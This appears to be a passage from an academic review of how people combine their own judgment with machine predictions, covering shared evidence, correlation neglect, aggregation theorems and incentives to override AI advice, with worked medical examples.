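Amin and colleagues model how shared evidence and its misuse interact. The person and the machine each use some cues from a common pool, such as test results, symptoms and patterns in past records. Each cue is a noisy measurement of an unknown quantity, such as the severity of a disease. The overlap is the share of the machine's cues that the person also has. If the machine uses 100 cues and the person has 67 of them, the overlap is 0.67.

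In the model, the quality of evidence is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Independent cues add precision, so a machine that uses more cues is more precise. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. For an ideal decision maker, the loss equals one divided by the total precision of the prior and all the evidence.

To find out what the machine adds, the ideal decision maker removes the part of its prediction that they could have predicted from their own evidence. What remains is independent of that evidence. If λ is the overlap, h the person's precision and m the machine's, the precision of this new part is

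n = (1 − λ)² / (1/m − λ²/h).

With prior precision p, the marginal value of the machine's prediction is then 1/(p + h) − 1/(p + h + n).

Suppose the prior, the person and the machine all have a precision of 1 and the overlap is 0.67. The new part of the machine's signal has a precision of 0.20, so the machine adds a fifth of the precision that an independent one would. The person's expected loss is 0.500 without the machine and 0.455 with ideal use of it. For someone who uses the machine ideally, its marginal value always rises with its precision and falls with the overlap and with the person's own expertise.

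A person with correlation neglect averages the prior, their own estimate and the machine's, weighting each by its full precision, so the shared cues count twice. If T is the sum of the three precisions, the person's expected loss is 1/T + 2λm/T². The first term is what the loss would be if the two sources were independent, and the second is the extra loss from the overlap.

The change in loss from advice is therefore its marginal value minus a loss from misuse. This split holds for any measure of loss, because the loss from misuse is the gap between actual and ideal use. In the opening example with shared errors, the marginal value is zero and the loss from misuse is 420. Amin and colleagues prove that for squared error and some related measures, the loss from misuse equals the average distance between the person's decisions and the ideal ones. The table gives expected losses for three machines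 when the overlap is 0.67 and the prior and the person each have a precision of 1.

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Ideal use of both | Person who counts shared cues twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.510 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.463 |

The weakest machine has a marginal value of 0.013, but the misuse loss is 0.023, so the person does better without it. At a precision of 1.0, the marginal value of 0.045 exceeds the misuse loss of 0.027, and the advised person does better than either the unaided person or the machine. At a precision of 1.3, the advice is worth still more to the person, but the machine alone does better than the two together.

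### Three patterns as the machine improves

For people who count shared evidence twice, the best arrangement depends on both the overlap and the machine's precision. If the overlap is below one half, advice helps the person however weak the machine is, because most of the machine's evidence is new to them. The joint decision is better than the person's or the machine's alone until the machine is precise enough to outperform it. With an overlap of 0.45 and the other values as above, this happens at a precision of about 1.55.

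If the overlap is somewhat above one half, advice from a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse. The advice mostly repeats what the person already knows, which leads them to give that information too much weight. At an overlap of 0.67, advice is harmful until the machine's precision reaches 0.68. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the pair does better than either alone (complementarity), and above that the machine alone does best.

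At a still higher overlap, above 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)), showing the prediction to the person is never the best arrangement. The person or the machine, whichever is more precise, should decide alone. The cut-off is 0.75 in this example.

The model also implies that making a machine more accurate may not reduce the overlap. If each new version draws more cues at random from the same pool, the proportion of cues that people already use stays the same. A hospital that wants less overlap would need to give the machine different evidence, such as data from a new sensor, or train it to predict what doctors tend to miss.

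### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. Their formulas imply this only under several conditions, one of which is that the person's evidence at least partly overlaps with the machine's. Without any overlap, the advised person has three independent sources (their own evidence, the machine's evidence and the prior) and the machine has only the last two, so the advised person outperforms the machine alone, however precise it is.

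The claim also depends on people never learning to remove the shared evidence. In the model, a person who has learned to do this never does worse than the machine alone, and does better if they have any evidence the machine lacks. In the table, ideal use of the machine with a precision of 1.3 gives a loss of 0.427, against 0.435 for the machine alone. Automation does better there only because people misuse the advice, so a hospital could respond with training or with a display that separates new evidence from old. But the advantage of ideal use over a strong machine alone may be very small, as it is here, and may not justify the cost of a doctor's time.

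A third condition is that the machine can become precise enough for automation to be best. In the model, the machine may lack access to some evidence, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, and this limits its precision. Suppose each cue adds 0.1 to precision and the person has ten cues. The machine can access fifteen cues, including six of the person's, so the overlap is 0.4 and the machine's precision cannot exceed 1.5. Automation would become best at a precision of about 1.71. Even with the best possible machine, a person who counts the six shared cues twice therefore still does better than the machine alone, with a loss of 0.384 against 0.400. The limit would rise if new sensors or digital records gave the machine access to more cues.

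### The same model for yes-or-no decisions

The thresholds above assume squared error, which penalises every exaggeration. A yes-or-no decision is wrong only if the evidence is on the wrong side of the cutoff, so an overconfident person may still decide correctly. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all the researchers behind the earlier model, adapted that model to such decisions. In their version, the person and the machine each sum up their cues as log-odds, and a person with correlation neglect adds the two totals.

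When yes and no are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of error are equally harmful, only the relative weight of the two totals matters. If the person and the machine are equally well informed, the ideal weights are equal, so counting the shared evidence twice doesn't reduce accuracy. It leads to wrong decisions only when one of them is better informed.

The same three regimes appear, but their boundaries shift. Suppose the overlap is 0.67 and the person is 76% accurate. Advice from a machine that is less than 66% accurate lowers the person's accuracy, but by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. If the machine is between 66% and 79% accurate, the pair is more accurate than either alone. For example, if the machine is also 76% accurate, the pair is 78% accurate. Above 79%, the machine should decide alone.

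For yes-or-no decisions with an even prior, the direct switch from person to machine occurs only if the person already knows all of the machine's evidence, whereas in the squared-error example it occurred at any overlap above 0.75. When the prior is uneven, the switch also occurs at lower overlaps. Kong and colleagues prove that if the person alone or the machine alone is at least as accurate as the two together at an even prior, the same is true at any other prior. Unequal harms work like an uneven prior, which is why correlation neglect did so much damage when false alarms were ten times as harmful as misses. Correlation neglect therefore matters more for rare diseases and unequal harms than for balanced questions.

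Giving the machine's log-odds less than full weight can partly compensate for the double counting. In the example with an overlap of 0.67, a person who gives them half weight is never harmed by a weak machine. But this person also gains less from a strong one, so the machine alone becomes the best option once its accuracy reaches about 78%, instead of 79%.

Kong and colleagues also estimated the overlap in data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after consulting one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and almost zero in moral reasoning. The difference between the two models suggests that overlap depends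 on the model as well as the subject. If every machine drew its cues at random from the same pool, overlap would depend on the subject alone.

When the overlap is this low, correlation neglect can do little harm. People did not neglect the overlap completely, but the data were not enough to determine how much of it they noticed. The larger problem was that people gave the models' evidence only 28% of its ideal weight. With GPT-4o, they were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. With Llama, they were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the model alone, which was not a statistically significant difference.

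These estimates rest on coarse measurements. People reported their confidence on a three-point scale, and the researchers inferred each model's evidence from how often it answered the same question correctly over up to 50 attempts. Laypeople answering test questions may also share much less evidence with a language model than a radiologist shares with software that reads the same image. The results show that a person and a machine together can fail to beat the machine alone without any double counting, but not that they share little evidence in medicine.

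### Does a high error correlation rule out a gain?

Overlap in two parties' evidence is hard to observe, but their errors are easier to count, so a limit based on how often they err together would be useful. The error correlation is zero if their errors are unrelated and one if they always err on the same cases. In the opening example, where the parties err together in 16% of cases, the correlation is 0.75.

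Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found such a limit for all rules that combine the two parties' answers and stated confidence. According to their theorem, some rule of this kind can beat the better party if the error correlation is below a threshold, and none can otherwise. They put the threshold for two equally accurate parties at roughly the accuracy of each, so two parties who are each 80% accurate would need an error correlation below about 0.8.

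They correctly argue that if two parties are equally accurate and nobody knows how confident either one is, choosing between them at random when they disagree gives exactly the accuracy of either one, however correlated their errors are. No other rule does better if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, both kinds of error are equally harmful, and each party is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Low error correlation creates more disagreements, but the decision maker gains from them only with some indication of who is right.

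The threshold fails when checked. For two parties who are 80% accurate, the published formula gives a threshold correlation of 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1. The formula matches the stated rule only at an accuracy of 50%. The paper restricts the formula to parties who are barely better than chance, but then applies the rule to parties with accuracies of 75% and 80%. It also states that nearly perfect parties need an error correlation near zero, whereas the rule would allow a correlation of almost 1. The paper leaves the full derivations to an extended version.

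Two independent parties who are each 80% accurate are both wrong in 4% of cases, so no rule that picks one of their answers can be right more than 96% of the time. If their evidence is normally distributed, as the paper assumes, the best possible accuracy is about 88%. Another formula in the paper, for the largest possible gain, implies an accuracy of about 97.7%, which is too high.

The impossibility claim also conflicts with the model of Kong and colleagues, in which two equally good parties gain from combining their evidence whenever their overlap is below one. For two 80% accurate parties with an error correlation of 0.8, the gain is about 0.2 percentage points. That is too small to matter in most services, but it means the benefit shrinks gradually as errors become more similar, rather than stopping at a threshold.

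Guo, Wu and Yiu compared their predictions with results from two image-labelling datasets, one with 16 categories and one with 10. In the larger dataset, the average gain was 4.2% for pairs below the threshold and 0.3% for pairs above it, the latter not statistically different from zero. A gradual decline in gains as correlation rose could also produce this difference. Predicted and observed team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, but any formula that starts from the accuracy of the two parties is likely to do well on that test. The sample size is also puzzling, because the paper reports 4,000 pairs but describes one pair for each participant and model, which gives at most 2,900 for 145 participants and 20 models.

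A hospital can instead use the previous section's ceiling on the accuracy of rules that pick one party's answer. That ceiling is the share of cases in which at least one party is right. For the two 80% accurate parties at the start, it is 96% if their errors are unrelated and 84% if they err together in 16% of cases. The hospital can calculate it using only records in which both parties judged the same patients independently.

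## Theory: deciding when the machine's accuracy is unknown

Hospitals often lack records in which a doctor and a machine judged the same patients independently. A hospital may still know from separate tests how accurate each one is, and that both give calibrated probabilities. This is not enough to decide what to do when they disagree, because the best rule also depends on how often they are wrong about the same patients.

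### Two hospitals with identical track records

Suppose two hospitals each see 100 patients, half of whom are sick. The doctor and the machine each answer "yes" or "no" for every patient, with either 80% or 60% confidence. When both have the same confidence they always agree, and otherwise they always disagree. The table shows how many patients the doctor and the machine each get right, assuming errors are equally common among the sick and the healthy.

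| Doctor's and machine's confidence | Patients | Hospital A: doctor right | Hospital A: machine right | Hospital B: doctor right | Hospital B: machine right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| 60% and 60% | 20 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 60% and 80% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated at both hospitals. For example, the machine at Hospital A gives 60 answers with 80% confidence, and 48 of them are right. That 80% is an average over two very different groups. The machine is right on all 40 answers where the doctor is equally confident, but on only 8 of the 20 where a less confident doctor disagrees.

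Following the more confident party gives 76 correct diagnoses at Hospital B but only 68 at Hospital A, fewer than either party achieves alone. Averaging the two probabilities or adding their log-odds leads to the same decisions. Following the less confident party gives 76 at Hospital A and 68 at Hospital B. To tell which rule they need, the hospitals have to know which party was right when the two disagreed. The parties' track records and how often they disagree don't help, because these are the same at both hospitals.

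### A theorem about fixed rules

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem affects nearly every rule. Their theorem covers any fixed, non-random rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a "yes" or "no". They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting, which is a much weaker standard than complementarity. Yet every reliable rule always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain or when the party it follows gives a probability of exactly 50%.

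For any other rule, the proof constructs a setting in which the rule is correct less often than either the doctor or the machine alone. For example, a rule that averages the two probabilities returns "no" when the doctor gives 60% and the machine 20%. The setting includes three patients with these probabilities, all of them sick. Two healthy patients to whom the doctor gives 60% and the machine 0% keep the doctor calibrated, and twelve healthy patients to whom the doctor gives 0% and the machine 20% keep the machine calibrated. The doctor is then correct for 15 of the 17 patients, while the machine and the averaging rule are each correct for 14. In a second group of 17 with the roles reversed, the machine is correct for 15 and the other two for 14 each. Over all 34 patients, the doctor and the machine are each correct for 29, and the averaging rule is correct for 28.

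The exception for certainty allows one kind of collaboration. If the hospital follows the doctor except where the machine gives 0% or 100%, it gets 31 of the 34 patients right. This is safe because a calibrated party is never wrong when it gives 0% or 100%, whatever the other party thinks. When it gives 95%, it is wrong in 5% of cases, and those may all be cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and having the other correct only obvious mistakes.

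In practice, nobody can verify from a finite record that a machine's "certain" answers are always right. Even if its first 300 were all right, the true error rate for such answers could plausibly be as high as 1%. If the doctor disagrees with only 1% of such answers, the machine could be wrong in most of those disagreements. The exception is more convincing when there is a separate reason to rule out a machine error, such as a laboratory result that the doctor has overlooked.

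The theorem concerns only the worst case. Adding log-odds is still the best rule when the signals are conditionally independent, but neither of the two hospitals meets that condition. The result also depends on scoring decisions as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues note that if the score is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging never does worse than the least accurate party. They leave open the case of more than two possible answers.

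Someone who knows nothing about how the sources' errors are correlated may prefer the rule with the best guaranteed result. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, show that with two states and two actions, this rule uses the best single source and ignores the rest. With more actions, the rule can use different sources for different comparisons. For instance, it might use one source to choose between waiting and ordering a test, and another to choose between testing and treating.

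The alternative is to learn the joint pattern from cases with known outcomes. An analyst would need the true diagnosis in about 65 disagreements to tell Hospital A from Hospital B with 95% confidence. Roughly 160 patients would yield that many. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows that people can learn the best policy more efficiently if the machine's confidence is perfectly aligned with their own.

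### Gaining from a machine of uncertain quality

People usually have only partial knowledge of a machine. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who is unsure how well the machine's predictions match the truth. The person wants a rule that never does worse than ignoring the machine and does better in at least one of the situations they consider possible. Although the title refers to complementarity, this standard compares the rule only with the person deciding alone, so a rule that meets it may still do worse than the machine.

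In the main model, a person forecasts a quantity, such as the effect of an experiment, and sees the machine's forecast of it. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the machine's forecasts resemble them. This is realistic for a scientist who can easily ask a language model about hundreds of possible experiments but can run only a few. The scientist doesn't know the covariance between the machine's forecasts and the true effects, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together.

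The person can safely move towards the machine's forecast if and only if

shared error < machine's guaranteed covariance with the truth × noise share of the person's signal.

The shared error is the highest value the person considers possible for the covariance between the two parties' errors once the truth is fixed. The guaranteed covariance is the lowest value the person considers possible. The noise share is the proportion of the variance in the person's signal that does not come from the truth. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any positive guaranteed covariance is enough. If they tend to go in the same direction, the machine has to be better or the person worse.

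The condition holds exactly when the machine's forecasts covary more with the truth than with the person's forecasts. Otherwise, moving towards the machine's forecasts may mainly reinforce what the person already believes.

Suppose true effects have a variance of 1 and the scientist's forecasts account for half of it, leaving an expected squared error of 0.50. The machine's forecasts also have a variance of 1, and their covariance with the scientist's is 0.3. If the scientist is sure that the machine's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the shared error is at most 0.1, which is below the limit of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The scientist can then add a tenth of the machine's forecast to their own, with both measured from the average effect. This lowers the expected error to 0.49 in the worst case, and to 0.45 if the covariance is 0.6. But if the covariance were only 0.2, the same adjustment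 would raise the error to 0.53.

A scientist who thinks the covariance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore has no safe way to use the machine. If she knew it was exactly 0.2, she could safely use the machine by moving slightly away from its forecast. Uncertainty about a machine's quality can thus be a bigger obstacle than poor quality.

### Changing a yes-or-no decision

Byun and Wilder extend the rule to a decision about whether to run an experiment, which pays off only if its effect reaches some bar. As in the model of shared evidence, only the part of the machine's forecast that the scientist could not have predicted from their own counts as new information. The scientist gives it the lowest weight that their assumptions allow, and then changes their decision in two situations:

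- They change "no" to "yes" if the new information is favourable and even a pessimistic estimate of the chance of success justifies the cost.
- They change "yes" to "no" if the new information is unfavourable and even an optimistic estimate of the chance of success does not justify the cost.

In all other cases they keep their own decision.

This makes overruling the person rare. In the numerical example, suppose an experiment costs half of what a success would pay, and the scientist expects the effect to fall 0.2 short of the bar. If they know only that the machine's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the machine's forecast must be 1.64 higher than expected before they switch to "yes", which happens in about 4% of such cases. If they knew the covariance was 0.6, a forecast 0.55 higher than expected would be enough, which happens in about 27%.

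The estimates are also cautious because the rule treats the chance of success as zero unless the pessimistic forecast reaches the bar. This is needed because favourable information raises the expected effect but also narrows the range of likely effects, which can make the effect less likely to reach a high bar. Even if a 30% chance of success would justify the experiment, the rule changes "no" to "yes" only when the pessimistic estimate of the chance is at least 50%.

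### Do people and language models make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and AI forecasting errors in two datasets. For ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, they compared 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions with GPT-5's forecasts and found an error correlation of 0.963. For the effects found in 43 survey experiments in social science, they compared human forecasts with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini and found a correlation of 0.216.

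They then tried to make the models' errors differ from people's by changing the prompt. Some prompts told the model to predict the human error and correct for it, others to reason differently from people, and another to ignore background information. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and dataset made the correlation between the model's errors and people's negative. In that combination, a contrarian prompt asked the model to forecast the survey experiments in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, and the correlation became −0.338. The prompt raised the model's own mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining its forecasts with people's reduced the error to 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 for the combination using the ordinary prompt and 0.00524 for the best use of the human forecasts alone.

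The ForecastBench figure is harder to interpret. The mean squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for the model's, both worse than the 0.25 that anyone would score by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The contrarian prompt more than halved the model's error, to 0.216, which suggests that many of the original forecasts favored the wrong outcome. If errors are the differences between forecasts and outcomes, they can also be correlated without any shared misjudgment. Two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone determines both. The survey experiments are therefore better evidence about shared errors, and the correlation there was modest.

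Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5, so these correlations may no longer hold. A more accurate model makes smaller errors, but they could resemble people's errors either more or less.

A pattern learned on one topic may also fail on another. Byun and Wilder used all topics but one to fit a formula for combining forecasts, then tested it on the remaining topic. Its error on survey experiments about attitudes to immigration was about six times that of a formula fitted to that topic. There was little difference for other topics, and the formula fitted to other topics did better on ForecastBench questions about prices. A hospital that has learned when to trust a machine in one department should therefore check that the pattern holds in another before relying on it there.

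### Learning about the machine from one's own decisions

Even a person who uses the same machine for years on the same kind of case may never find out how good it is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who supervises a machine that is either better or worse than the doctor. For each patient, the doctor decides as well as they can whether to perform a biopsy. They learn whether the machine was right only if they perform one, and otherwise their opinion of the machine stays the same.

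Suppose the doctor is 80% accurate for sick and healthy patients alike, and the machine is either 90% or 70% accurate. The disease affects 10% of patients, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 10%. The doctor should follow the machine if they think it is more likely to be 90% accurate than 70% accurate, and otherwise follow their own judgment.

If the machine is the better type and the doctor trusts it, it flags 90 sick and 90 healthy patients out of every 1,000. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 9/7, but each false alarm divides them by three, so the doctor's trust falls. The doctor overlooks that the machine left 820 patients unflagged, whereas the worse type would have left only 660. Counting the unflagged patients as evidence would more than make up for the false alarms.

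Once the doctor loses trust in the machine, they biopsy the patients they themselves think may have the disease. These biopsies also test the machine's "no" answers, most of which turn out to be right, so the doctor's trust recovers. The doctor then follows the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough (in this example, when fewer than about 33% of patients have it), such a doctor never settles on an opinion of the better machine.

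The opposite failure, lasting trust in the worse type of machine, can occur when the condition is common. Suppose 80% of patients have the disease, a biopsy is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 80%, and the machine is the worse type. Of every 1,000 patients, it flags 560 sick and 60 healthy ones. A doctor who trusts it finds that about nine in ten flagged patients are sick and trusts it more, without learning that it missed 240 sick patients. A doctor who initially distrusts it is more likely to reach the right conclusion, because their biopsies reveal some of those misses. In this example, lasting trust in the worse machine is possible whenever more than about 65% of patients have the disease.

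In the model, a doctor permanently distrusts the better machine only if the doctor also gives its errors too much weight. If half of the patients are sick, a doctor who treats each error as more than about twice as strong evidence as it is will eventually reject the better machine for good. A less biased doctor will come to trust it. Persistent overriding is therefore not proof of prejudice against machines. De Véricourt says in ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), that people may instead be failing to learn how to use machines correctly.

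These failures disappear if the doctor sees every patient's outcome, for example through follow-up of those who had no biopsy. They also disappear if the doctor draws the right conclusions from patients whose outcomes remain unknown, by considering how often each type of machine would have flagged them. In the example where 10% of patients are sick, giving these cases only about 43% of their proper weight is enough for the doctor to recognise the better machine.

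## Theory: decision makers who gain or lose by contradicting the machine

The doctors in the previous sections cared only about how many errors they made and how harmful those errors were. Real doctors may also care whether the machine made the same error. A doctor who misses a tumour can share the blame if the machine missed it too, but not if she dismissed its correct warning. She may also earn more credit for catching the machine's mistake than for agreeing with a correct prediction. These incentives can lead people to ignore useful evidence even when they know exactly how accurate they and the machine are.

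### The price of disagreement

In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, a decision maker who agrees with the machine gets a payoff of 1 if they are right and −1 if they are wrong. If they contradict the machine, the payoff is at least 1 for being right and −1 or less for being wrong.

When a decision maker overrides the machine and is right, they are right alone instead of wrong together. When they override it and are wrong, they are wrong alone instead of right together. The ratio of the possible gain from dissent to the possible gain from conformity, here called the dissent ratio, is

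γ = (right alone − wrong together) / (right together − wrong alone).

If only correctness matters, the ratio γ is 1. If being right when the machine is wrong has a payoff of 3 and the other payoffs stay neutral, γ is 4/2 = 2. If instead being wrong when the machine is right has a payoff of −3, γ is 2/4 = 0.5. Overriding has a higher expected payoff than following the machine when the probability that the override is right exceeds 1/(1 + γ). This threshold is one half when γ is 1, one third when γ is 2 and two thirds when γ is 0.5.

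The stakes add ln γ, in log-odds, to the weight of the person's own signal whenever it disagrees with the machine. If γ is 2, the weight rises by 0.69, and a person who is 80% accurate acts as if they were 89% accurate. If γ is 0.5, the weight falls by 0.69, and the same person acts as if they were 67% accurate. As with neutral stakes, the person follows the machine, follows their own signal, or uses both and takes the likelier answer when the two disagree. The boundaries between these strategies also stay the same, except that ln γ is added to the person's weight.

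A person with a very high ratio would answer against both signals even when they agree, for the chance of being right alone. With a prior of 60% for "no" and two parties who are each 80% accurate, a person with a ratio above about 10.7 would answer "no" when both signals pointed to "yes".

### When a better machine leads to worse decisions

Suppose the true answer is "no" in 60% of cases, the person is 80% accurate, and the dissent ratio is 0.5. When the machine is slightly less than 75% accurate, the person uses both signals and is right in about 81% of cases. Once its accuracy passes 75%, the person copies it every time, and joint accuracy drops to 75%.

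The change comes from the cases where the machine predicts "yes" and the person's signal points to "no". When the machine is 75% accurate, these are 18% of all cases, and "no" is right in two thirds of them (12% of all cases). That is exactly the break-even point for overriding at a ratio of 0.5. With a slightly better machine, "no" is right less than two thirds of the time, so the person stops overriding, which corrects errors in 6% of all cases but creates errors in 12%.

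Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this point the dependency threshold. The table shows joint accuracy for the same person with machines of different quality.

| Machine's accuracy | Neutral stakes | Dissent costly (ratio 0.5) | Dissent rewarded (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| 74% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| 76% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 83.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 85% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
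| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 87.6% |

If this person finds it very unpleasant to be wrong after contradicting the machine, a machine that is 76% accurate leaves them worse off than having no machine, because they copy it even though they know it is less accurate than they are. The pair achieves complementarity only if the machine's accuracy is between about 73% and 75%, compared with 73% to 86% when the stakes are neutral.

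The opposite case, the humility threshold, occurs when dissent is rewarded. Suppose the machine is 80% accurate and the ratio is 2. A person whose own accuracy is just below 75% still accepts the machine's "no" when their own signal says "yes", and the pair is right in about 81% of cases. Just above 75%, the person answers "yes" in those cases. They are right only about a third of the time, but the credit for being right when the machine is wrong is large enough to justify the risk. The person now ignores a machine that is more accurate than they are, and joint accuracy drops to 75%. Training that raised the person's accuracy from 74% to 76% would therefore make the decisions worse.

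### Who should have the better signal?

With neutral stakes, joint accuracy is the same whether the person or the machine has the better signal. Lagziel and Tsodikovich prove that it can differ when dissent is rewarded. Suppose the ratio is 1.6, the prior is still 60%, and one party is 80% accurate and the other 78%. A person who is 78% accurate uses both signals and is right in 82.3% of cases, while a person who is 80% accurate ignores the machine and is right in 80%.

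The reward adds 0.47 to the weight of the person's signal. If the person has the weaker signal, its weight rises to 1.74, which is 0.35 more than the machine's 1.39. The prior has a weight of 0.41, so it can still outweigh that difference when it favours the machine's answer. If the person has the stronger signal, its weight rises to 1.86, which is 0.59 more than the machine's 1.27, and the prior is too weak to outweigh the difference.

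Lagziel and Tsodikovich conclude that results are typically better when the machine has the better signal, but the same formulas give the opposite result when people lose by contradicting the machine. With a ratio of 1/1.6, the stronger person uses both signals and reaches 82.3%, while the weaker person copies the machine and reaches 80%. A hospital would need to know whether its doctors gain or lose by contradicting the machine before applying the result.

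### Good advice and less effort

So far the person's accuracy has been fixed, but it also depends on how carefully they look. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a person and an AI who both search for the best option. The person decides how hard to search before knowing whether the AI has found anything. When the AI succeeds more often, the person's effort matters less, so they search less.

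For example, suppose a person who searches with effort e finds the best option with probability e. The effort lowers their utility by e²/2, and finding the best option raises it by 0.8. Without an AI, they choose an effort of 0.8 and succeed 80% of the time. With an AI that succeeds half of the time, effort brings them half the benefit, so they reduce it to 0.4. At least one of the two then succeeds in 50% + 50% × 40% = 70% of cases, which is worse than the person alone. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time before the two together do better than the person alone.

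This person is saving effort that would usually have been wasted, rather than being lazy or overconfident in the AI, and the employer bears part of the resulting loss. Athey and colleagues show that an employer may therefore prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best available, even if the employer and the worker want the same outcome. If their interests differ, giving the worker the final say increases effort, because a worker who finds the options can then choose the one they like best. The employer might even choose what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the worker dislikes enough to work hard to avoid them.

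The success rate depends on when the person learns whether the AI has found anything. If they learned before starting to search that it had found nothing, they would put in the full effort of 0.8 in those cases, and the success rate in the example would be 90%. But a real machine that is wrong usually gives an answer anyway, so the person may not know which cases need their effort. A later section describes experiments that measured how much people reduce their effort.

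The problem gets worse when decision makers lose by contradicting the machine. A doctor who will copy the machine whatever their own examination shows has no reason to examine the patient carefully.

### Recommendations as a reference point

The model with four payoffs treats every disagreement alike. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), the decision maker suffers an extra loss only when an override turns out to be wrong, and this loss may be larger for overriding a warning than for overriding a reassurance.

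They give institutional reasons for this asymmetry. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a defendant against a lenient recommendation may never face criticism, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The extra loss can also be psychological. According to prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point, a harm that the doctor would have avoided by following it counts as a loss.

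The extra loss lowers the probability of disease above which the doctor treats a flagged patient. If the loss is F for a false positive and M for a miss, plus an extra D for missing a disease that the machine flagged, this threshold falls from F/(F + M) to F/(F + M + D).

In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, the doctor was right to clear the 116 patients whom only the algorithm flagged, because 41% of them had the disease and the threshold was 50%. An extra loss equal to 42% of the harm of a miss is enough to lower the threshold below that share. The doctor then treats every flagged patient, whatever their own signal. Since they already left the unflagged patients untreated, their decisions now match the algorithm's exactly, and accuracy falls from 90% to the algorithm's 88%.

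McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when decision makers suffer an extra loss for wrongly contradicting the machine, giving them any recommendation can be worse than giving them none. This cannot happen to an ideal decision maker who neither gains nor loses by contradicting the machine. The distortion matters most in difficult cases, because someone certain of the answer does not fear being wrong.

As a remedy, they propose that the machine give the distorting recommendation less often, or sometimes give none. In one of their examples, a doctor and a machine each see an independent score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the patient is sick if the two scores add up to at least 1. The table gives the lowest achievable error rates when misses and false alarms are equally harmful. In the last column, the doctor is so afraid of missing a flagged disease that they treat every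 patient the machine says to treat.

| Machine's output | No extra loss | Doctor never clears a flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Treat" or "don't treat" | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| "Treat", "don't treat" or "don't know" | 8.3% | 10.0% |

To achieve an error rate of 16.7% with the fearful doctor, the machine should recommend treatment for only a third of patients instead of half. Adding a "don't know" option lowers the error rate by 6.7 percentage points for the fearful doctor and 4.2 for the other doctor. The option helps both by giving them more information, and it also lets the fearful doctor use their own judgment in some cases without contradicting a recommendation.

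Withholding the borderline probabilities can still help if the doctor sees a full probability instead of a recommendation. It would not help an ideal decision maker, who would only lose information. A hospital would need to know how much its doctors fear going against the machine to choose which probabilities to withhold.

Evidence from bail hearings suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing what judges stand to lose from certain decisions. For instance, a judge who released a defendant in line with a recommendation might expect less blame if the defendant then committed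 a crime.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Malpractice law may penalize doctors for contradicting an AI, and several experiments have measured how potential jurors judge doctors who do. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led one, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 lay people judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

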